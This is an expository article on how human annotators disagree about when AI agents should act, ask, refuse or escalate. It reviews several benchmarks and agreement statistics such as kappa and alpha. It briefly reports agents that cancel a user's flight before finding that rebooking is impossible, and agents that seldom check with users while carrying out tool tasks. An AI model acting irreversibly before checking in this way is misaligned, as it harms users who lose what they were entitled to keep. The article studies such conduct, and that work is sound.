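# Annotator disagreement about when an AI system should abstain or escalate

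## What annotators judge and how their agreement is measured

Developers train and test AI systems using the recorded judgments of annotators, people who read and assess a system's responses. Much of this work is about quality, such as which of two summaries is more accurate or which explanation is easier to follow. In some of it, annotators judge whether the system should have answered or acted at all. A chatbot can answer a question about a drug or send the user to a pharmacist. An agent, a language model with tools for sending email, editing files or spending money, can carry out an instruction immediately or check with its user first. Annotators often disagree about such choices, and whether their disagreement is error or information depends partly on exactly what they were judging.

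A system abstains when it chooses not to give the requested answer or take the requested action, whether it refuses, says it does not know, or stops. It escalates when it hands the decision to a person, for example by asking the user for approval or referring the case to a reviewer or a professional.

In an invented case, a user tells an agent to "tidy up the old threads" in a mailbox that a whole team shares. The agent finds 40 messages and is about to delete them permanently. Of ten annotators who look at the case, six say the agent should ask first and four say it should act.

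### The responses open to a system

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 short scenarios about agents, separates four responses that other tests often merge. The agent should act when it has enough permission and information. It should ask for permission when the action is clear and possible but the user should approve it first. It should ask for a missing fact when it cannot do the task without it, and it should refuse when the action is wrong for some other reason, for instance because it would do harm.

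In the shared mailbox case, deleting the 40 messages counts as acting. "May I permanently delete these 40 messages?" asks for permission, and "Does 'old' mean before this year?" asks for a fact. A reply that the agent will not destroy a team's correspondence is a refusal. The two questions look alike, but approval answers only the first. Pochampally tested this by sending the same approval whenever an agent stopped to ask. The agents went on to act after 117 of 120 simple permission questions, a third of questions about timing, and three quarters of questions that mixed permission with a request for information.

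Which response fits depends on small details. One of Pochampally's instructions is "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." Moving a thumbnail to the Trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, is a reasonable way to follow it. Permanently deleting the thumbnail calls for a different response, even under the same instruction.

*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts thousands of refusals from public training data by whether the model cannot comply, because it lacks a skill, a tool or some information, or should not comply, because of law, privacy or a developer's instructions. Some refusals fit both categories. For example, a text-only model asked for a graphic image cannot make one and should not.

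*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, distinguishes questions that are missing a detail from questions that nobody can yet answer. A user who asks how much prednisone to give a dog on a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram has left out the dog's weight, and the question can be answered once the user supplies it. When a question has no documented answer, more detail from the user doesn't help, and the honest reply is "I don't know".

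The last possibility is to refer the case to someone with more authority. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines this step strictly. The agent suspends its work, sends the decision to a higher authority such as a human approver, and resumes only when the answer arrives. In the mailbox case, that person might be the team's manager rather than the user who gave the instruction. Referral takes someone's time, because somebody has to read the request. In the model in *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), the system makes a prediction, estimates the chance that it is right, and weighs the expected loss from acting against that from escalating. If a wrongful deletion would be twenty times as bad for the team as a needless question, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above one in twenty.

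*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test built from 263 pairs of agent tasks, defines abstention differently, counting both refusals and requests for clarification. An annotator using this definition and one using Pochampally's could judge the mailbox case identically and still record different labels.

### From a judgment to a trained model

In much of the data that developers use for training, annotators see one request and two responses and mark the better one, rather than choosing from a list of response types. In the mailbox example, the first response might list the 40 messages and ask for approval, while the second deletes them and reports that the job is done. An annotator who thinks the agent should ask picks the first. The record shows only which response the annotator preferred, not whether they cared about the permission, the permanence of the deletion or merely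 the politeness of the message.

Developers train a reward model on many such choices to give any response to a request a score, which is higher for the kind of response annotators preferred. The standard Bradley-Terry formula converts the gap between two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other. Developers then adjust the system to produce higher-scoring responses. If annotators mostly favoured asking in cases like the mailbox, asking will tend to score well, and the trained system will ask more often, including in situations no annotator saw. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the system directly on the pairs.

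Annotators have a good deal of power over which requests an assistant declines, particularly when their instructions give little detail. As von Recum and colleagues point out, Bai and colleagues trained a "helpful and harmless" assistant in 2022 by having annotators choose the more helpful and less harmful response at each turn, without a clear list of the requests the assistant should decline. The annotators' choices therefore defined which requests those were.

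### Did it abstain, and should it have?

Annotators can agree that a response was an abstention without agreeing that abstaining was right. Von Recum and colleagues define these judgments as separate functions. One takes the developer's instructions, the user's input and the system's output, and returns 1 if the output is a refusal. The other takes only the instructions and the input, and returns 1 if a refusal *should* occur. They set the second function aside because such judgments vary with culture, law and personal outlook. Their agreement statistics measure whether annotators assign refusals to the same categories, so they are not evidence that people agree on when to refuse.

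Kirichenko and colleagues determine separately whether a model should abstain and whether it did. Each question in their collection has a label for whether abstaining is appropriate. A second language model reads the response and outputs "yes" or "no" for whether it abstained. This judge was right 88% of the time on a sample that people had annotated.

Abstention is mostly easy to recognise in a chatbot but harder in an agent, which can do one thing and write another. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancel a flight, discover that no suitable replacement exists, and only then tell the user that the rebooking cannot go ahead. The final message resembles restraint, but the user has already lost the seat. For tasks that change something, they therefore check the log of tool calls for any action the agent should have withheld, and the closing message for an explicit refusal or request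 for clarification. An agent that stops without saying so also fails, so this test is stricter than the ordinary sense of abstention.

Whether the agent *should* have abstained is a different sort of judgment, and sometimes the designer of a test builds in the label. Kirichenko and colleagues deleted the context before the final question in mathematics problems, so that the answer no longer followed from the text. Liu and colleagues started from a task the agent should complete and changed a single element of the request, the environment or the tools so that it should hold back. The label in the mailbox case can't be built in this way, because all the information is there and the question is how much the words "tidy up" authorise.

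For such cases a developer has to ask people. Pochampally had three computer-science students label every scenario independently, each in a random order, using written definitions of the four responses and without seeing what any model had done. They also rated their confidence and could add a note. The label most of them chose became the reference label. A model under-intervenes if it acts when the reference label is to ask or stop, and over-intervenes if it asks or stops when the label is to act. Pochampally treats these labels as an informed reference point rather than as the truth, which seems right given that they come from only three people.

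Agreement on whether an agent escalated doesn't imply agreement on whether it should have. If the agent had asked the mailbox's user for approval, all ten annotators would presumably agree that it had escalated, but they could still split six to four on whether it should have.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Raw agreement, the share of cases on which two annotators give the same label, flatters them. Two people flipping coins would match about half the time, as Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, remind their readers, who are veterinary eye specialists. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

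kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the cases. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

Suppose two annotators label 100 cases. Both say "escalate" on 30 and "act" on 40. On 15 cases only the first says "escalate", and on another 15 only the second does. Each annotator therefore says "escalate" 45 times and "act" 55 times. By chance, they would both say "escalate" in 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 of cases and "act" in 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, so the expected chance agreement, p_e, is 0.505. Raw agreement is 0.70, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.39.

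Krippendorff's alpha approaches the same problem from the side of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. The calculation starts from a table of how often each pair of labels occurs on the same case, with agreements on the diagonal and disagreements off it. *K-Alpha Calculator*, which describes an online tool for computing alpha, calls this table a coincidence matrix. For the 100 cases above, D_o is 0.30. The pooled labels are 90 "escalate" and 110 "act", and the probability that two labels drawn at random from that pool differ is 0.497, which is D_e. Alpha is therefore about 0.40, almost the same as kappa.

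Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of annotators and with missing labels. On an ordered scale, it can also count a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 1 and 2. The ten annotators in the mailbox case split six to four, so 24 of their 45 pairs disagree. The maximum for ten annotators and two labels is 25, from an even split, so this case contributes nearly as much disagreement as possible.

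### What rare labels do to the figures

Now suppose very few of the 100 cases call for escalation. Both annotators say "escalate" on 2 cases and "act" on 88. They disagree on the other 10, and each annotator is the only one to say "escalate" on 5 of those.

| | Both labels common | "Escalate" rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "escalate" | 30 | 2 |
| Both say "act" | 40 | 88 |
| Splits (each way) | 15 | 5 |
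| Raw agreement | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.505 | 0.870 |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Alpha | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Raw agreement has risen by 20 points, but kappa has fallen because it corrects for chance agreement. Each annotator now chooses "act" in 93 of 100 cases, so they would agree on 87% of cases by chance. They disagree on ten cases, which puts their actual agreement at 90%, only 3 points above chance.

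Feinstein and Cicchetti described this effect in 1990. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares three tables that all have a raw agreement of 0.90 but have kappas of −0.05, 0.44 and 0.74. Kowalska and colleagues found the effect in real data from two examiners who judged whether dogs were fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers kept the 53 agreements but rebalanced the table so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, kappa rose to 0.77. The effect also appears in Pochampally's research on agents, where two reviewers checked whether tool calls carried out the intended action. They agreed on 97.0% of 200 calls, but kappa was only 0.687.

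A low kappa is therefore weak evidence that annotators were confused. Two careful annotators who each mislabel 5% of cases at random will have a kappa of about 0.81 if half of the cases truly call for escalation, but about 0.25 if only 2 in 100 do. In the second case, their expected counts, rounded, match the right-hand column of the table. Two annotators who make no mistakes but hold different views on ten borderline cases could produce the same counts, and therefore the same kappa.

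One problem with kappa is how it estimates chance agreement. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes the objection that this estimate depends only on how often each label occurs. Two annotators may say "act" nearly every time because they correctly see that nearly every case is harmless, but the formula attributes most of their agreement to chance. It also assumes that annotators guess on every case, which real annotators don't do.

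The low figure partly reflects real disagreement. In the right-hand column, at least one annotator said "escalate" on 12 cases, and both did on only 2. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement for each label separately, as twice the number of cases where both annotators used the label, divided by the total number of times the two annotators used it. This gives 0.95 for "act" and 0.29 for "escalate". The 0.29 should worry anyone who wants to know whether annotators can pick out the rare dangerous case, and the raw agreement of 0.90 doesn't show it.

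Fixed thresholds do not help much in interpreting agreement scores. Researchers usually treat alpha values below 0.67 as too weak for reliable conclusions and values of 0.80 or more as reliable. *Agreement Between Novice Visual Assessment and Classifications Derived from Markerless Motion Capture*, a study of how people rate others standing up from a chair, repeats these cut-offs but warns against relying on them when the labels are unbalanced. Kowalska and colleagues call the equivalent scales for kappa somewhat arbitrary.

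Alpha also does not distinguish systematic bias from random variation, which *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists as its drawback. Suppose the first annotator said "escalate" and the second said "act" in all ten splits in the right-hand column. Alpha would still be 0.24, and kappa would rise slightly, to 0.26. Ten splits in one direction look much less like slips of attention than five in each direction, and they suggest that the first annotator has a lower threshold for calling in a human. A developer could see this in the four counts, but not in either coefficient.

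## How far annotators agree that abstaining or escalating was right

Annotators usually agree on whether a system abstained. Agreement on whether it should have abstained was far lower in two studies that left the answer open, but high in a third, whose designers had built the answer into the cases.

### Whether a system abstained

To check how well the language model that scored their agents matched human readers, Liu and colleagues had three members of their author team label 200 agent responses as abstentions or not. All three gave the same label to 91.5%, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more annotators, was 0.865. Three people from outside the team then labelled 80 new responses. They were unanimous on 75, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.913. Abstentions made up about 32% of the responses in the first round and 40% in the second, so neither label was rare enough to distort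 the coefficient.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) obtained nearly the same figure for chatbots in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*. Their three annotators, all postgraduate students in computer science, read 100 responses by models of five sizes to questions from AbstentionBench. The annotators were unanimous on 93 of the responses, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.896.

A firm rule probably helped the annotators agree. Li and colleagues told them to count a response as an answer whenever it gave a concrete one, however much hedging there was in the reasoning before it. For their automatic detector, a keyword filter backed by a language model, they instead instructed the model to look for explicit expressions of uncertainty. The detector labelled 43 of the 100 responses as abstentions, while the human majority labelled 33, and kappa between the two was only 0.664. Most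 of the 13 responses that the detector wrongly labelled as abstentions either hedged at length before committing to an answer or gave a valid negative answer such as "Neither". People following the detector's instructions might have disagreed with each other about some of these.

Liu and colleagues also had to refine their definition, because their scoring model missed partial abstentions, in which an agent blocks the dangerous step and completes the safe ones. They added these cases to the model's instructions. The high kappas therefore describe agreement under definitions that researchers had already refined, and new annotators with a one-line brief would probably agree less.

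Agreement can also slip over which kind of abstention occurred. Pochampally had two language models read the one-sentence reasons that other models gave for their decisions and sort them into the four responses, without seeing the original choice. The two coders almost always agreed (kappa 0.974), but both read the reasons for 41 of the 146 refusals as being about missing permission. In another part of the study, the tested models replied in a sentence or two of free prose instead of choosing from a menu, and kappa between two model coders was 0.746. Because the coders were not people, these figures only suggest that "refuse" and "ask for permission" are easier to tell apart on a menu than in a reply.

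### Three students and 156 scenarios

Pochampally had three unpaid students label 156 scenarios. The students had not helped to build the test. For each scenario, they saw an instruction, some context and one proposed action, and chose one of the test's four responses.

The three students all chose the same response on 79 scenarios and split two to one on 70. On the remaining 7, each chose a different response, and Pochampally left these unresolved rather than settling them by discussion. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.437 across the four responses (95% interval 0.352 to 0.518). Treating the three ways of holding back as a single label raised it to 0.543 (0.440 to 0.640), but even the top of that interval is below the usual threshold of 0.67.

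The published agreement rates for each pair of students make it possible to work out where the splits lie:

| How the three students labelled a scenario | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| All three would act | 44 |
| All three would hold back, in the same way | 35 |
| All three would hold back, in different ways | 24 |
| Split on whether to act at all | 53 |

The students therefore disagreed about whether the agent should go ahead in about a third of the scenarios. In another 24, they agreed that it should not, but disagreed about whether it should ask for permission, ask for a fact or refuse. Agreement on this narrower choice was poor. For the 59 scenarios in which all three agreed that the agent should not go ahead, the interval for alpha runs from 0.007 to 0.415.

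The students chose "act" in 210 of their 468 labels, so rare labels can't explain the low alpha for acting versus holding back. Two labels drawn at random from that pool would differ with probability 0.4958, and the students' labels on the same scenario differed with probability 0.2265, which gives an alpha of 1 − 0.2265/0.4958, or 0.543. The students rarely chose "refuse". One did so 12 times and the others 5 and 6 times, only one scenario ended with "refuse" as its majority label, and five of the seven unresolved scenarios include a vote to refuse. We can therefore learn very little from the data about when people think an agent should decline outright.

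The students' confidence ratings did not help identify the doubtful cases. One student gave the top rating of 5 to 155 of the 156 scenarios, while another averaged 3.30. Pochampally did not pool the ratings because the students had used the scale so differently.

Some of the disagreement looks like error rather than a difference in values. In 12 scenarios, Pochampally intentionally left out a fact that the agent needed. In one, the user asks the agent to move "the final report" to an archive folder, but there are two files of that name and the proposed command names neither. All ten models in the study asked for the missing fact all 600 times. Most of the students chose to ask in only 8 of the 12 scenarios. In 3 others most chose "act", and in the last there was no majority.

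Other evidence suggests that the students differ in stable ways. Sixteen scenarios are rewordings of others in the set, and each student gave the original and the rewording the same label 83.3% of the time. Two students gave the same scenario the same label only 63.5% to 68.6% of the time, depending on the pair. Pure carelessness would not make students more consistent with themselves than with each other. However, sixteen scenarios is a small sample, and they may be easier than the rest.

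### When nobody asked for the action

The most informative part of the test is its 48 matched pairs. The two scenarios in each pair are meant to differ in only one feature, so if that feature matters to annotators, their votes should differ too. There are 12 pairs for each of four features: whether the user asked for the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether the action can be undone, and whether other people will see the result.

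In one pair, the agent proposes to move a meeting called Project Sync to 3 PM. In the first version, the user has told it to do that. In the second, the user said only "Review my calendar for conflicts tomorrow and tell me what you find." All ten models would move the meeting in the first version and hold back in the second. In both versions, most of the students would move it.

Across the 12 pairs of this kind, the share of votes for acting fell from 80.6% (29 of 36) when the user had requested the action to 52.8% (19 of 36) when the user had not. The number of scenarios in which "act" was the majority label fell only from 9 of 12 to 8 of 12. A developer who kept only the majority labels would wrongly conclude that few people care whether the user requested the action.

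The students also differed in how much their labels changed between the two versions. Out of 12 scenarios, the number labelled "act" fell by only 1 for one student and by 7 for another. These two seem to have followed different policies rather than applied one policy with varying care. Someone who asks for a review of tomorrow's conflicts may be glad to find one already fixed, especially when a calendar change is easy to reverse, but "tell me what you find" can equally limit the job to reporting. Pochampally suggests that the students may have read the user's delegation more broadly than intended. He adds that a majority label may hide real disagreement, and the vote counts support this.

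The models behaved quite differently from the students. Each model's rate of acting fell by 78.3 to 100 percentage points, and the models treated the user's request as a firm boundary. Whether that is better or worse than what the students did depends on what users want, and nobody asked users about this.

The other three features are harder to interpret. Changing the stakes or reversibility moved the majority label by about 10 points, or one pair each. Changing visibility did not move it at all, and the majority chose "act" in every scenario. The label had almost no room to move for stakes, because the majority already held back in 90% of the low-stakes versions. Of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility, 13 also changed something other than the intended feature, such as whether the task could succeed. The comparison based on the user's request has neither problem, so it deserves the most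 weight, although its 12 pairs come from only three families of situations.

### What the splits do to a model's score

Disagreement among annotators directly affects the scores of systems tested against their labels. The table gives results for five of Pochampally's ten models. Agreement is the percentage match with the students' majority label, and a lower Brier score is better.

| Model | All 149 resolved scenarios | 79 unanimous | 70 split two to one | Brier score against the votes |
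|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4 | 83.5 | 62.0 | 0.336 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7 | 79.0 | 57.1 | 0.463 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7 | 68.6 | 47.4 | 0.455 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1 | 72.7 | 41.7 | 0.599 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6 | 60.8 | 39.1 | 0.648 |

Every model agreed with the majority less often on the split scenarios than on the unanimous ones, by roughly 19 to 31 points. Part of that drop is arithmetic, because a system that copied one of the three students at random would match the majority on every unanimous scenario but on only two thirds of the split ones. That is a 33-point drop, even though the system's judgment is no worse on the split scenarios.

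A model's score also depends heavily on which annotator is the reference. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with one student on 77.9% of scenarios and with another on 52.7%. The order of the models was fairly stable across the three students, so the labels can be used to rank models, though not to claim that a model is "right 70% of the time".

The Brier score compares a model's answers with the full split of the students' votes. For each possible response, it subtracts the share of the students' votes from the share of the model's five answers and squares the difference. It then adds up the squares, so lower scores mean a closer match. Suppose two students would act and one would ask. A model that acts in all five trials scores (1 − 2/3)² + (0 − 1/3)², or 0.22. A model that acts three times and asks twice scores about 0.01, and one that always asks scores 0.89. Measured against the majority label,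 the model that always acts would be right every time, and the one that acts three times would be right only 60% of the time.

This changes how some models compare. Qwen 3.6 27B and GPT-5.6 Sol match the majority about equally often, but Qwen's Brier score is much better. Qwen leans less towards acting than Sol and is far less consistent, giving the same answer in all five trials on 52.6% of scenarios, compared with 87.8% for Sol. Across the ten models, answers were about as stable on split scenarios as on unanimous ones, and the models agreed with one another equally often on both. The variation therefore doesn't come from what divided the students, and it shouldn't be read as awareness that people disagree. Each scenario also had only three voters, so a single vote moves the target by a third.

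A system can often agree with the majority while largely ignoring the facts that should matter. Pochampally wrote a rule that asks for a fact if the text contains one of 15 phrases about missing information, asks for permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. It matched the majority on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs. Pochampally wrote the rule as a deliberate counterexample after seeing the scenarios, so comparing its score with the models' scores isn't fair.

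The models' decisions moved in the intended direction in 22 to 34 of the 48 pairs, while the students' votes did so in 20. The students were less responsive than every model by this measure, which is a reason not to treat responsiveness as a measure of correctness.

Pochampally also gave the models 48 of the scenarios in five formats meant to be equivalent, which reordered, reworded or removed the options. One model's rate of acting changed by 52.5 points across formats, while the steadiest model's changed by 4.2. Balancing the order of the four options brought every model closer to the students' votes. The students all used the same interface, so it is unknown how much a different format would have changed their labels.

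All ten models asked the user less often when they had to carry out the task with tools than when they judged a proposed action in the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which agreed best with the students, chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of its tasks by asking. The cause is unclear because the two settings differ in several ways, including whether the model sees the proposed action. Still, labels on proposed actions may be a poor guide to how often a deployed agent will check with anyone.

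None of this seems to come from an inability to follow rules. Pochampally tested three models on cases where a written policy determined whether to act or ask, and their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on each type of case) ranged from 97.3% to 100%. The policy supplied the answers, so no people labelled these cases.

### Choosing the moment to step in

In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) had three annotators mark where to intervene in a single run of 56 actions, in which a Claude agent fixed a bug in astropy, a software library for astronomers. For each action, they could flag any of three interventions. "Pause" meant that the agent should halt, for example because it was about to repeat a failing strategy. "Reflect" meant that it should consider alternatives, and "clarify" meant that it should spell out what was unclear before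 going on. The instructions said that intervening should be the exception.

The three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 of the actions. Six actions received flags from two annotators, and none received flags from all three. Alpha for where they placed flags, regardless of which intervention they chose, was 0.047. Two annotators agreed on whether to flag an action about 73% of the time, compared with about 71% expected by chance.

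The coefficient doesn't exaggerate the disagreement by much, even though flags were rare. When one annotator had flagged an action, the probability that another had flagged it too was 12 in 58, or 21%, compared with the 17% of actions that annotators flagged overall. Knowing that one annotator wanted to intervene at a particular point was therefore almost no help in predicting whether another would.

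One pair of annotators agreed more than the average suggests. They had 8 and 6 flags and shared three, where about one would be expected by chance, and their kappa was 0.349. The annotator with 15 flags shared three with the annotator with 8 and none with the annotator with 6. Of those 15 flags, 13 were "clarify" and none were "pause". Agreement on the type of intervention was no better, with an alpha of 0.226 for "reflect" and below zero for "clarify".

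Exact matching may understate how far the annotators agree in practice. Two annotators who flag actions 42 and 43 count as disagreeing, although a supervisor who stepped in at either point would probably have helped just as much. Modgil describes the annotators as converging on one general region, a long struggle late in the run. A measure that allowed a few actions of leeway would show whether they chose different moments in the same episode. We can't tell from the outcome who was right, because the agent eventually fixed the bug.

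One annotator at first flagged 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification, apparently thinking the task was to name the type of each step. Modgil discarded those labels and had the annotator start again with a brief that stressed how rare interventions should be. This was a reasonable correction, and Modgil reports it openly, but the alpha of 0.047 was calculated after it. The new brief stopped the excessive flagging, but the annotators still didn't agree on which actions to flag. A later erratum concerns the paper's automatic triggers and doesn't change the annotators' results.

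The study used one run and three annotators, which is too little to estimate how well annotators agree on timing in general. It does show that seemingly sensible instructions can leave annotators with almost no agreement.

### High agreement on constructed cases

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Liu and colleagues, who asked people to check the tasks as well as the agents' responses. Each pair of tasks had one version in which the agent should act and one in which it should abstain. Annotators rated a pair as well designed if the first version was feasible, the second contained a genuine reason to hold back, and the background instructions favoured neither. Otherwise, they rated it as flawed. The rating was therefore partly a judgment about whether abstaining would be right.

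Three of the authors rated the same 100 pairs and judged 96%, 94% and 98% of them well designed. They were unanimous on 89, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.045 because nearly every rating was positive. Liu and colleagues relied instead on Gwet's AC1, which is less distorted by lopsided labels and came to 0.921. Three outsiders then rated 40 different pairs and were unanimous on 39, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.866.

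Raw agreement was high in both rounds. The outsiders' kappa rose mainly because they found a few flawed pairs and agreed about them. All three rejected two pairs, and two of the three rejected another. The 39 out of 40 is the figure to rely on.

The number is impressive, but the annotators had an easier job than Pochampally's students. They knew which version was supposed to call for abstention and only had to confirm that a real reason was present, while the students had to choose a response with no hint of what the designer expected. Someone could agree that a task contains a genuine reason to pause and still think, if asked without that hint, that a sensible agent would carry on.

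Inbox clean-ups suggest how this could happen. In the instructions for their scoring model, Liu and colleagues use "clean up my Gmail" as an example of a request that an agent should ask about, because it might mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. Pochampally's test includes two inbox clean-ups among its boundary cases, and the majority of students chose "act" in both. The cases differ in that the students saw one specific action and could judge whether it was a fair reading of the request. Even so, an annotator trained on one project's labels would have to set aside some of that training to work on the other.

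### Why the figures differ so much

The choice of cases probably explains much of the gap. Liu and colleagues generated tasks that each contained one deliberate reason to abstain, checked them automatically, then read samples and fixed problems over three rounds. Few ambiguous tasks were likely to survive this process. Liu and colleagues agreed slightly less about task quality in categories that tested ambiguity itself, such as requests that could mean several different actions. Pochampally kept the ambiguous scenarios because they were the subject of the study. Modgil used a run of 56 real actions, which included whatever cases happened to occur.

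Case selection can't be the full explanation, however. The 12 scenarios with a missing fact were as clear as any in the constructed tests, yet Pochampally's students failed to reach the expected majority on 4 of them. The cause may be the protocol, which required the students to separate permission from information using only written definitions, though ordinary speech doesn't distinguish the two. The number of labels seems to matter less, since merging four responses into two raised alpha by only about 0.11.

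The evidence on training is mixed. In Liu's study, outsiders had slightly higher agreement than the team's own authors, who had spent months with the material, both on whether agents had abstained and on whether the tasks were sound. This suggests that finished written criteria can largely replace shared experience. In Modgil's study, extra guidance about how often to intervene changed how often an annotator flagged actions, but agreement on when to ask for clarification stayed below chance.

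No one has varied these factors one at a time. One way to start would be to give the 12 pairs about unrequested actions to two groups, one with Pochampally's short definitions and one with a detailed rulebook, and compare how the annotators in each group split. If the rulebook group converged, the disagreement would have come from the instructions. If it stayed divided, either the rulebook didn't settle the question or some annotators rejected its answer.

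So far, the low agreement figures come from six people. Three were unpaid computer-science students with a background in AI, who judged short invented scenarios. The other three read the log of one software repair. None of them owned the calendar, files or money at stake. People who do might make different judgments about when a system should abstain or escalate, or agree with each other more.

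## Errors, missing facts, unclear rules and differing values as sources of disagreement

Two annotators can disagree because one misread the case or because they hold different views. A developer can't tell which from the labels alone, and needs definitions of each cause that can be checked against data.

### Noise and signal

Variation among labels is noise if it would not recur when the same people labelled the same case again. It is signal if it recurs and depends on something identifiable, such as a fact about the case, the wording of a rule or an annotator's view. Variation that recurs for no known reason can't be classified until someone finds one.

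Other definitions are harder to check. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, define noise as unwanted variation that hides the true label, which assumes that a true label exists. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise as a mismatch between the label an annotator reports and what the annotator really thinks. This definition doesn't require a true label, but nobody can observe a private judgment directly, and relabelling is the closest practical check.

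Disagreement that counts as signal because it is repeatable can still come from a mistake. One annotator in Modgil's study misunderstood the task and flagged nearly every action, and would presumably have done the same the next day. Those labels were informative about the instructions but not about when to interrupt an agent.

A split can also recur when the individual votes are noise. Suppose all ten annotators are torn over the shared mailbox, and each says "ask" 60% of the time, more or less at random. A second round would probably produce another split close to six to four, but with different people on each side. Each annotator would repeat their own label only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and two different annotators would match equally often. If the six and the four instead hold settled views, everyone repeats their own label, but only 21 of the 45 pairs of annotators match. Telling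 these cases apart therefore requires checking whether each person gives the same label again, because the vote count can stay the same in both. When annotators are torn, their split still shows that the case is a close call, but it doesn't show that people who voted differently hold different views.

### Four ways to reach six to four

The mailbox split could be the result of errors. Perhaps all ten annotators would say "ask" after a careful reading, but four missed the word "permanently". If each annotator makes mistakes on 10% of cases, independently of the others, four or more out of ten will make a mistake on the same case in about 13 of every 1,000 cases. A large dataset could contain a few such splits through carelessness alone. If a tenth of its cases split like this, independent mistakes at that rate couldn't explain it.

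A missing fact could produce the same votes. The description seems complete, but it leaves out whether the team keeps a copy of its mail elsewhere. Six annotators might assume there is no copy and four that there is one, even though all ten agree on what the agent should do in either case.

The rule could also be unclear. Suppose the instructions require the agent to ask before "any destructive step the user has not requested". Six annotators think "tidy up" is not a request to delete anything, and four think it is.

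Finally, the annotators could weigh the same risk differently. Suppose they all think there is a 1 in 10 chance that the team still wants some of the messages. Six consider a wrongful deletion 20 times as bad as a needless question, and four consider it only 5 times as bad. Under the method DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use to weigh such errors, the six want the agent to ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 20, and the four only when it is above 1 in 5. At 1 in 10, only the six label the case as one where the agent should ask.

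| Source | Why four annotators say "act" | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | They missed "permanently" | The same annotators relabel the case later | Most of the four switch to "ask" |
| Missing fact | They assume the team has a copy | State whether a copy exists | The votes converge, in a direction that depends on the fact |
| Unclear rule | They read "tidy up" as a request to delete | Add a rule on what "tidy up" covers | The votes converge, and annotators accept the rule |
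| Differing values | They consider a mistake less serious | Compare the same people across many cases | The same people keep choosing "act" at moderate risk |

The paper on Annotator Policy Models, which model how individual annotators label, proposes a similar division. Real disagreements can have several sources at once. One of the four annotators might have missed a word while the other three disagree about the rule.

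### How the tests work, and where they can mislead

Relabelling only works if annotators can't see their first answers and have had time to forget them. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) reports a test in which five annotators each rated 60 pictures a second time. Their new ratings correlated at 0.788 with their own earlier ones, while ratings from different annotators correlated at 0.673 across the dataset. Annotators agreed with themselves more than with each other, but some of the difference between them would have appeared even if one person had given all the ratings.

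Weak preferences seem to be less stable than strong ones. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of chatbot responses and repeated the comparisons three days later. Their original "slightly better" choices were inconsistent enough on the second round that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. An annotator who narrowly favours asking in the mailbox case could easily choose differently a few days later, yet a plain vote would count that choice as much as a firm one.

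A more demanding version of the test has annotators reconsider their reasons as well. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another and explain each answer. The annotators later reviewed the labels and explanations, including their own. In 188 of the 500 items (37.6%), at least one annotator found an error in their own work. The share is probably lower in ordinary data, because the researchers drew the items from a collection on which earlier annotators had split. Still, people might cite just this sort of item as an example of legitimate disagreement.

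Adding a fact is a fair test of whether its absence caused the disagreement only if annotators had assumed different things about it. If the developer adds that the 40 messages are evidence in a lawsuit, all ten annotators will probably say "ask", including those who originally disagreed about how much a mistake matters. The new fact has then changed the case without explaining the original split. It is better to ask annotators what they assumed and then write one version of the case for each assumption.

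A new rule can force agreement in a similar way. Aroyo and Welty (2015) found in *Truth Is a Lie* that more precise guidelines removed disagreement without improving label quality. Under one set of guidelines, annotators had to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from Washington counted as locating her in Washington. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a research team that worked so hard to get consistent ratings of television violence that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as a crime series.

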